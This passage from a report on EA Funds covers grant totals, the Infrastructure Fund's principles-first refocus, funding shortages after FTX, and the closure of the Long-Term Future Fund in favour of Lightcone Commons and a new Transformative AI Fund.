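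The fund also supported people between jobs, with mixed results. It gave $15,500 to someone who wanted to leave a PhD for a career in biosecurity, the prevention of dangerous disease outbreaks. The recipient completed three final-round work trials but decided to finish the PhD and planned to return $5,500.

The fund's own reports give the following totals. The acceptance rates leave out applications that the managers rejected without a full evaluation.

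| Period | Grants | Total | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2021 | 26 | $1.2 million | 45% |
| May–August 2021 | 42 | $1.7 million | 71% |
| September–December 2021 | 68 | $2.4 million | 78.5% |
| 2022 | 264 | $11.3 million | 51% |
| January–early June 2023 | 83 | $2.1 million | 43% |
| 2024 | 40 | $1.4 million | not given |
| 2025, to late November | 34 | $2.4 million | not given |

Small donors gave the fund about $1.4 million in the first eleven months of 2021, too little to pay for its growth. The fund was on course to grant more than $5 million and had begun asking large funders for the difference. It had received $500,000 from Open Philanthropy and $699,000 from the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn.

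### The "principles-first" refocus

By 2023 Daniel had stepped down and Caleb Parikh was interim chair. Parikh thought the fund had never had a clear aim. It had paid for podcasts, rationality meetups, AI safety retreats and even new global health projects, so its managers had to decide, for example, how a career in global poverty compares with one in preventing extinction. Parikh and Zhang (2023) proposed a narrower purpose in *EA Infrastructure Fund's Plan to Focus on Principles-First EA*. The fund would support people trying to work out how to do the most good, whatever cause they choose. These people should count everyone's welfare impartially and care how many are affected.

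Research comparing causes would qualify, as would student groups that discuss all of them. An introductory website on AI safety would not, nor would a local AI safety group, a university global health society or a fundraiser for global health charities alone. A professional group in an American technology hub was a borderline case, and should apply to the Long-Term Future Fund if it turned out to be mostly about AI safety.

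Parikh argued that individual donors could not easily judge a fund with no clear goal, and that a narrower fund would let managers specialise and help other funders see which gaps to fill. He also thought effective altruism had drifted from nurturing a community towards recruiting for particular causes, and had recently done little to identify new problems worth working on. Barnes expected the change to offset other funders' growing support for work tied to a single cause.

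The main objection came from a commenter who could see where AI and animal projects could apply but not where global health projects could, since the Global Health and Development Fund did not take applications. Linch Zhang agreed that this was the plan's most important short-term problem. Zhang doubted that the fund's donors wanted to pay for meta work and said it had been hard to find grantmakers keen to assess it.

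Another reply questioned whether global health meta work could beat giving to GiveWell's charities. The first commenter answered that it could draw on money that would never have gone to those charities. Suppose a start-up grant creates a charity that is half as effective as GiveWell's best, and the charity attracts $1 million a year from donors who would otherwise have achieved almost nothing. That would do about as much good as giving GiveWell's best charities an extra $500,000 a year. The arithmetic is right, but the estimate depends on knowing what donors would have done otherwise, which was also the weak point in the estimate for Singer's book.

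Harri Besceli, who joined as a manager in 2024, wrote in *Brief updates on EAIF* that the team was happy with the new focus but was not working on the clearer definitions and metrics that the plan had promised. Besceli spent about 20 hours a week on the fund and the other managers about five. The fund had asked Alex Barry to evaluate its past grants and planned to publish a version of the results. Barry had received $11,849 from the fund in 2021, so the evaluation was not fully independent.

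The fund has not strictly excluded AI safety work. Cause-specific community building still received $86,574 in 2024, or 6% of the total. In early 2025 the fund gave $393,510 to an unnamed programme whose graduates had published papers on AI alignment at leading conferences.

### From spare money to a shortage

In November 2024 the EAIF told donors that it did not need their money yet. Besceli (2024), in *EAIF isn't currently funding constrained*, reported that the fund had $3.3 million and expected to spend $2.5 million in 2025. Besceli also wrote that the funding bar had risen and that the fund would now probably reject some projects it had once supported. One reader found it odd that the fund had money to spare while groups such as EA Poland were short of it. A few weeks later Harris (2024), in *Ideas EAIF is excited to receive applications for*, invited requests of any size, including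 some above $500,000.

By the spring, the fund had become more constrained by funding. *Update EAIF is now more funding constrained* reports that Open Philanthropy had withdrawn from some areas, and that established projects that had lost its support were turning to the fund. The managers had also spent less than a week of full-time work looking for applicants, which led to a $280,265 grant to Ark Philanthropy, a start-up that advises very rich donors. The managers said they had raised their standard for grants only slightly, and one of them guessed that the typical applicant waited about four weeks for a decision.

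In the same update, the managers defended a $50,000 grant for a mental health programme for about 175 effective altruists. The applicants' model predicted gains worth about 30 years of full-time work, or roughly two months per participant, at a cost of less than $300 each. The managers acknowledged that this might be a little optimistic but still expected the programme to be very cost-effective.

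In *Marginal Funding at EAIF*, Besceli (2025) expected in November 2025 that the fund would end the year with $0.9 million after granting $2.8 million. It would need to raise another $1.9 million to grant $2.8 million again in 2026. Besceli also promised a payout report on earlier grants.

### The search for a head

CEA first advertised for a full-time head of the EAIF in spring 2026. In *A brief update on EA Funds, and a recruitment announcement*, Loïc Watine, the director of EA Funds, left the fund's future focus largely to the new head. The first search evidently failed, because the Centre for Effective Altruism (2026) advertised again with a deadline of 10 August, offering $157,435 a year in the United States, including pension contribution. The fund's web page names four advisers but no head, so the post may still be vacant.

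The new head will also run the Community Building Grants programme, through which CEA pays for professional effective altruism groups in cities and countries. The programme will keep its own budget and grantmaking process. Watine called the combination a natural fit because one person could see how all the money for groups was being spent. But in 2021 the EAIF began funding group organisers where CEA's programme did not, and an organiser whom CEA turns down may now face the same decision-maker at the EAIF. Watine acknowledged that part of the fund's value lies in supporting work that CEA would not prioritise itself.

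### The Animal Welfare Fund

CEA's main evidence for hiring full-time heads is the Animal Welfare Fund. Under Karolina Sarek, its full-time chair, the fund published a three-year strategy, began looking for projects instead of waiting for applications, and went from raising roughly $3 million a year to $9.9 million in 2025. Zach and Oscar noted that this was almost as much as in the previous three years combined. Watine expected a similar growth rate in 2026, and CEA mentioned "tens of millions more expected" in its second job advert. In August 2026 the fund invited proposals on cage-free housing for laying hens, in Zoë Sigle's *Request for Proposals for Cage-Free Laying Hen Welfare*.

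Leadership probably explains some of the growth, since part-time managers rarely had time to write a strategy and talk to donors. It is hard to tell how much it explains from one fund over little more than a year, and a few large gifts could account for much of a $7 million increase. The other funds are a poor comparison because CEA was doing little public fundraising for them. The EAIF also doubled its grants between 2021 and 2022 without a full-time head, while relying heavily on large funders.

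The fund's impact also depends on where the money would have gone otherwise. If most of it came from donors who already supported animal charities, the fund gained influence over their giving but did not add $7 million to the cause. Zach and Oscar plan to judge the funds partly by how much extra money they raise. The Transformative AI Fund, which also has a full-time team, will provide a second test.

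### The Global Health and Development Fund

GiveWell still recommends the Global Health and Development Fund's grants, as it has from the start. A commenter on Watine's announcement objected that donors who trust GiveWell can give to it directly, and argued for a fund that backs smaller and newer projects. The commenter wrote that GiveWell now directs so much money that it often passes over opportunities too small to absorb much of it, and that small global health projects have nowhere in EA Funds to apply. Another reader, who works in mental health, suggested funding charities that look good only if one rejects some of GiveWell's philosophical assumptions.

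The fund has gone beyond GiveWell's list of top charities. A commenter on Vollmer and Deere's 2021 announcement pointed to grants for randomised trials, including research on preventing Covid, which could lead to new proven programmes. But GiveWell has its own All Grants Fund for donors who accept more risk, and Zhang guessed in 2023 that many EA Funds donors wanted something only 10–20% riskier than that.

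Watine had partly anticipated the objection in his announcement. He was interested in finding ways for the fund to add value beyond GiveWell's recommendations, but did not consider this urgent while GiveWell kept supplying good grants.

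## Money after FTX and the closing of the Long-Term Future Fund

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had become one of effective altruism's largest donors. Its Future Fund paid for longtermist projects, including work on AI safety. When the exchange went bankrupt in November 2022, the Future Fund shut down, and many projects had to look for money elsewhere.

Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) counted 35 applications a month to the Long-Term Future Fund in late 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023. The table combines their payout figures with those in *December 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues) and *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues). Desk rejections are applications that the managers turned down without a full evaluation.

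| Period | Grants | Paid out | Per month | Accepted, counting desk rejections | Accepted, leaving them out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August–December 2021 | 34 | $2.08 million | $0.42 million | not given | 54% |
| January 2022–April 2023 | 327 | $12.16 million | $0.76 million | 37.4% | 50.0% |
| May 2023–March 2024 | 141 | $5.36 million | $0.49 million | 19.3% | 23.7% |

Monthly spending fell by about a third after April 2023 but stayed a little above its late 2021 level. Applicants' chance of getting a grant fell further, by roughly half. The managers thought applications had improved in 2023, so the lower acceptance rate was probably due more to the shortage of money than to weaker proposals.

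The managers raised their funding bar at the end of 2022. Bergal estimated that the new bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year. In July 2023 the fund had $992,871 left, about one month's spending, and the managers put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that had cleared the higher bar.

The shortage also made the fund's managers reconsider older grants and the stipends they set. In 2022 the fund had given $200,000 to the three founders of Manifold Markets, a site where people bet play money on future events. Linch Zhang, who had recommended the grant, still admired the team in June 2023 but had become more confused about the grant's value, partly because $200,000 was now much harder to replace. Habryka had been setting researchers' stipends at roughly 30% below industry pay. He now wondered whether the fund should pay much less and accept losing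 some talented people, so that projects could better survive the next shock.

### Open Philanthropy's match

In 2022, Open Philanthropy supplied 40–45% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money and 84% of the infrastructure fund's. In August 2023 it replaced its fixed grants with a matching offer, which *EA Funds organisational update* describes. For six months it would add $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million per fund. A fund that raised $1.75 million would get the full match, for a total of $5.25 million.

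Parikh expected donors to give the Long-Term Future Fund about $120,000 a month without a special appeal, or $360,000 with the match, but the managers wanted to spend $1 million a month. Linch Zhang (2023) asked the public for $2.7 million over six months, and within about two weeks the fund had raised $1.1 million, worth $3.3 million after matching. By 21 December, the fund had used up its match. The infrastructure fund had drawn only $1.3 million, and Zhang did not expect it to reach the limit before the offer ended in January.

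EA Funds and Open Philanthropy also wanted more distance from each other. The chairs of the two funds worked at Open Philanthropy, where Claire Zabel supervised them. Zabel also sat on the board of Effective Ventures' British charity and met Parikh regularly to advise him on EA Funds. After FTX, Parikh wanted small projects to depend less on a single funder and people to feel freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy. More distance would also leave each organisation less exposed to the other's mistakes. Both chairs agreed to step down, and Parikh began reporting to a different board member. One commenter suspected that Open Philanthropy simply wanted to give the funds less in future, and that the match was a kind of farewell grant.

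Vaughan had discussed in 2017 the worry that an extra dollar from a donor would lead Open Philanthropy to give a dollar less. The match partly answered this worry, because an extra dollar now led Open Philanthropy to give two dollars more. But Zabel wrote that this money would probably have gone to other longtermist grantmaking. In that case, a donor who gave $1 moved $2 from other projects, and the match tripled the good done by the gift only if those projects would have done no good with the money.

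The separation was also incomplete, as Open Philanthropy later recommended two more grants to EA Funds, totaling $5,026,513, for running costs and for the two funds to give out as grants. Open Philanthropy's *EA Funds Operating Expenses 2025* (2025) records another $602,000, mainly for salaries.

Readers of *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* asked why Open Philanthropy did not fund the best applications itself, if they were as good as the fund's managers said. Habryka answered that Open Philanthropy could not handle so many small grants. The Long-Term Future Fund managed them with the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff. Bergal, who worked for both organisations, estimated that only about 10% of the fund's higher-rated applicants also applied to Open Philanthropy. At the time, Open Philanthropy had no open call for technical AI safety work and only one person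 working full-time on such grants.

Another reader pointed out that the website promised an answer within eight weeks, while the average wait was about two months. Zhang apologised and called the criticism very fair. The shortage of money was making the delays worse, because managers were holding applications until donations came in and spending time on fundraising instead of replying to applicants.

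### What an extra dollar would buy

In August 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* tried to show donors what an additional gift would buy. Donors often assume that their money pays for a charity's average project, or even its best one. Parikh ranked six months of applications by their average score on the managers' scale from −5 to +5, then added up the cost from the top of the list to see how far down each budget would reach. He and Zhang picked applications at random from each stretch of the list, and Zhang blended them into fictional examples.

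| Budget for six months | Score needed | Examples of what the extra money would fund |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | far above 2.9 | A year's research by a highly recommended computer science PhD ($55,000); four months of a vital contractor at a leading AI safety institution ($40,000) |
| $1 million | above 2.9 | A technology policy consultant at a US think tank ($50,000); a physics PhD student moving into AI safety ($7,500) |
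| $5 million | 2.5 | A Spanish translation of a blog series on why this century matters ($15,000); two weeks' work on antitrust law and AI safety ($2,500) |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | A project management workshop ($10,000); a researcher whose previous grant had produced little ($85,000) |
| $10 million | below 2.0 | A trip to present a paper that the managers thought unimportant ($2,000) |

The fund required a score of 2.0 before November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 when the post appeared. With $1.2 million, it could pay for everything in the first two rows and $200,000 worth of projects from the third. A donor who gave at that point was therefore funding something like the translation, even if they liked the fund because of the PhD researcher.

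By the same arithmetic, the managers thought the shortage was a good time to give, because the next grant on the list gets better as the bar rises. Habryka thought the next $1.3 million would pay for some of the best grants he had seen as a grantmaker. Many of the applicants had just finished SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, and wanted to continue their projects. At the old bar, the fund would have struggled to find enough good applications to spend $7.5 million in six months.

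Zhang also described a typical borderline applicant, a student or recent graduate of a leading university who wants six to twelve months' pay for a project that their mentor likes but the managers don't. The applicant has attended effective altruism events and seems able, but has done nothing exceptional. Such a grant would have barely passed in early 2022 and narrowly failed at a bar of 2.5.

The ranking is rough because managers scored applications mainly to decide whether they were above or below the bar, and took less care over the clear cases. The examples also include little about the applicants, who mattered a great deal to the real decisions. The post was part of a fundraising campaign, but it included advice to give elsewhere if donors thought another organisation would make better use of the next dollar, and few charities publish the weakest projects they would support.

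The Long-Term Future Fund repeated the exercise that November by describing some of the most promising projects it had recently turned down. One was a $25,000 study of a language model that plays chess. By the spring of 2024 the funding bar had fallen back to about its early 2023 level, and Zhang told donors to treat the projects on that list as ones the fund would now narrowly accept. *The Grant Decision Boundary*, which the fund published in November 2024, described another set of borderline cases.

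### A separate fund for AI donors

In the 2023 appeal, Zhang and Parikh also planned a fund for donors who worried about AI but had no interest in effective altruism or longtermism. This became the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, or ARM Fund, which Parikh manages. Like the older fund, it practises hits-based giving, which the ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* compares to venture capital.

The Long-Term Future Fund was mostly an AI fund by then, so the ARM Fund offered donors a clearer purpose rather than very different grants. It also gave some of the managers a place to continue grantmaking after 2026.

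### Why the managers closed the fund

The Long-Term Future Fund still had about $3.7 million when its managers stepped back in August 2026, so lack of money did not force the decision. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh gave his own reasons and said that his colleagues might not share all of them.

He first pointed to the growth of the field. Few funders supported AI safety in 2017, but several now make large numbers of grants for technical research, policy work and career changes. The fund had already responded to this growth once. It had been paying Logan Smith $40,000 every six months for research that included sparse autoencoders, a method for finding understandable concepts inside a language model. Anthropic published similar work at about the same time, and interest in the field grew. The managers then raised their bar for this kind of research because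 other funders and employers were supporting it. Zhang was proud of the early grants, though a senior researcher who read a draft of the report thought Anthropic's version had been much more valuable.

The managers also thought they had more useful things to do than evaluate small grants. Habryka, for example, had just started Lightcone Commons, a platform through which several funders can support the same projects. Parikh's remaining reason was that unusual grants caused trouble for CEA. He thought CEA's caution was reasonable but did not want to work within its limits. He described this as a preference and did not expect it to be a problem for the new fund, since unusual grants remain within its scope and CEA is trying to make them easier.

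Parikh could have handed the old name to a new team, but he thought a new name would lead donors and applicants to treat the fund as a new effort and judge it on its own record. The outgoing managers felt that donors had trusted them in particular, so they kept control of about $2.8 million and gave about $0.9 million to the new fund. The split let them spend the money they kept without lowering their standards for grants much, and it let the new fund make grants without raising money first.

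### Charity law and unusual grants

EA Funds operates through charities, so donors can get tax relief, but the money has to serve charitable purposes. Paying an individual is legal if the work benefits the public, but the charity must be able to show that the payment is more than a gift. This is harder when someone wants a year to read and think than when a university hires a researcher. A company can receive a grant for a charitable project, but the charity has to make sure the money does not just enrich the owners.

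Policy-related projects also need legal review, because American charities may not support candidates for office and can do only limited lobbying. Explaining the risks of AI to lawmakers is usually fine, but urging them to pass a particular bill may count as lobbying. For a $20,000 grant, the review can cost a noticeable share of the money.

Foreign payments depend on the laws of both the sender's and the recipient's countries. Habryka wrote in the launch post for Lightcone Commons that, in his experience, sending grants to Russia or India was close to impossible. A reader in India replied that Indian law restricts foreign donations but treats payment for services differently, so a research contract might work where a grant would not. Habryka thought this was a fair point and promised to look into it.

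Lightcone Commons has a non-profit for charitable grants and a company that can sign contracts with other recipients. A rich donor who does not need a tax deduction can use the company to support a business or a lobbying group. But donors to the Long-Term Future Fund gave to a charity, so the fund's money presumably has to meet the charitable rules wherever the managers send it.

### Lightcone Commons

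The managers sent most of their share through this platform and set aside the rest for applicants already waiting for an answer. The platform listed about $2 million from the Long-Term Future Fund in its first round. Other first-round funders included Jaan Tallinn, who offered $10 million if others matched it, Dustin Moskovitz with about $5 million, and the ARM Fund with about $2 million. Habryka expected the round to distribute $15–25 million.

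Evaluators on the platform list projects in the order they would fund them, and funders choose which evaluators to follow and how closely. When two funders want the same project, they share its cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one funder is giving away $8 million and would support a project up to $100,000, while the other is giving away $2 million and would support it up to $150,000. The larger funder pays $80,000 of the first $100,000, and the smaller funder pays the other $20,000 and all of the remaining $50,000. Neither can block the other's grants. The method was developed for earlier funding programmes, which have used it to distribute more than $100 million.

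Habryka was now a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, the head of Lightcone, which was receiving the fund's money, and an evaluator who helped decide where that money went. Lightcone normally charges 3% for the platform and 2% for evaluators, but it waived both fees on the fund's contribution. Together, the fees would have come to about $100,000 on $2 million. One reader welcomed the waiver but argued that the bigger risk was bias in choosing recipients, many of whom would be friends or former colleagues of the people deciding. The reader thought such conflicts were inevitable in a small field and acceptable if everyone recognised them.

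The waiver does not reduce that risk. Other evaluators can criticise a recommendation, which gives some protection, but they cannot block it. Lightcone's staff also rate every application before the evaluators read it, and another commenter asked whether this would steer money towards projects the staff liked.

Lightcone Commons' homepage, *The commons without the tragedy*, announces that the first round's grants have been decided and links to a report on them. Lightcone Commons requires less disclosure than the old payout reports provided. According to its *Apply for funding* page, each funder chooses whether to publish its grants, and each evaluator chooses whether to publish a ranking. The Long-Term Future Fund's donors therefore depend on the former managers to explain how they used the last of the money.

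### The Transformative AI Fund

EA Funds opened the Transformative AI Fund on the day the closure became public. Lowe Lundin, who had led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, runs it full-time, with Parikh as an adviser. The fund pays mainly for technical AI safety, AI governance, and forecasting and training that support them. A small minority of grants may go to other questions, such as whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. Unlike its predecessor, the fund supports work on pandemics and nuclear weapons only where AI is involved.

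Most grants will be below $150,000, and Lundin's team expects few above $300,000. The team wants to support people at the start of a project, when $25,000 can determine whether a trial happens. Anyone can apply at any time, which the team hopes will bring in ideas no funder would have thought to request.

The argument for the fund depends on a forecast about AI wealth. EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that new fortunes from AI could add $37–100 billion a year to what donors intend to give, with much of the early money aimed at making the arrival of advanced AI go well. Zvi (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, likewise expected a lot of new money from people selling shares when Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Lundin's team thinks that there are too few organisations to use such sums well and that new ones need time to grow. More people would try to start one if they could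 get a small grant without months of fundraising.

The timing is the riskiest part of this bet. If the money arrives late, or its owners prefer large established groups, the fund will have helped start organisations that nobody wants to keep funding. The team points to Coefficient Giving, which raised its 2026 support for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, partly because it expected more giving later. That was a similar bet, but in global health, where existing programmes were ready to use the money.

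Parikh also expects much more money but doubts that "evaluator hours" are the main obstacle to spending it well. He thinks the field most needs people who notice important ideas that others overlook and act on them quickly. He had defended part-time managers on those grounds. If he is right, a full-time team could miss the best projects even if it answered every applicant promptly.

The disagreement is narrower in practice. Parikh accepts that working through many small applications takes dedicated staff, and his own fund's slow replies are good evidence for that. He also wanted to keep a place where people without connections could apply. Lundin's team is counting on an open call to attract the overlooked ideas, but somebody still has to recognise them. Outside advisers who do the work themselves could help, though they would slow the process somewhat.

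In *Transformative AI Fund*, Giving What We Can lists the fund as an option for donors but does not yet recommend it. It plans to evaluate the fund once there are grants to review, most likely in early 2027. It considers the former managers' decision to hand over part of their balance a good sign. This is fairly weak evidence, since the managers also wanted to help a new fund get started and kept three times as much to distribute themselves.

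The team promised quarterly reports with representative explanations of its grants and totals that include private grants. The first report is due before the end of 2026 and should also give figures on response times, for which the team declined to set a public target at launch.
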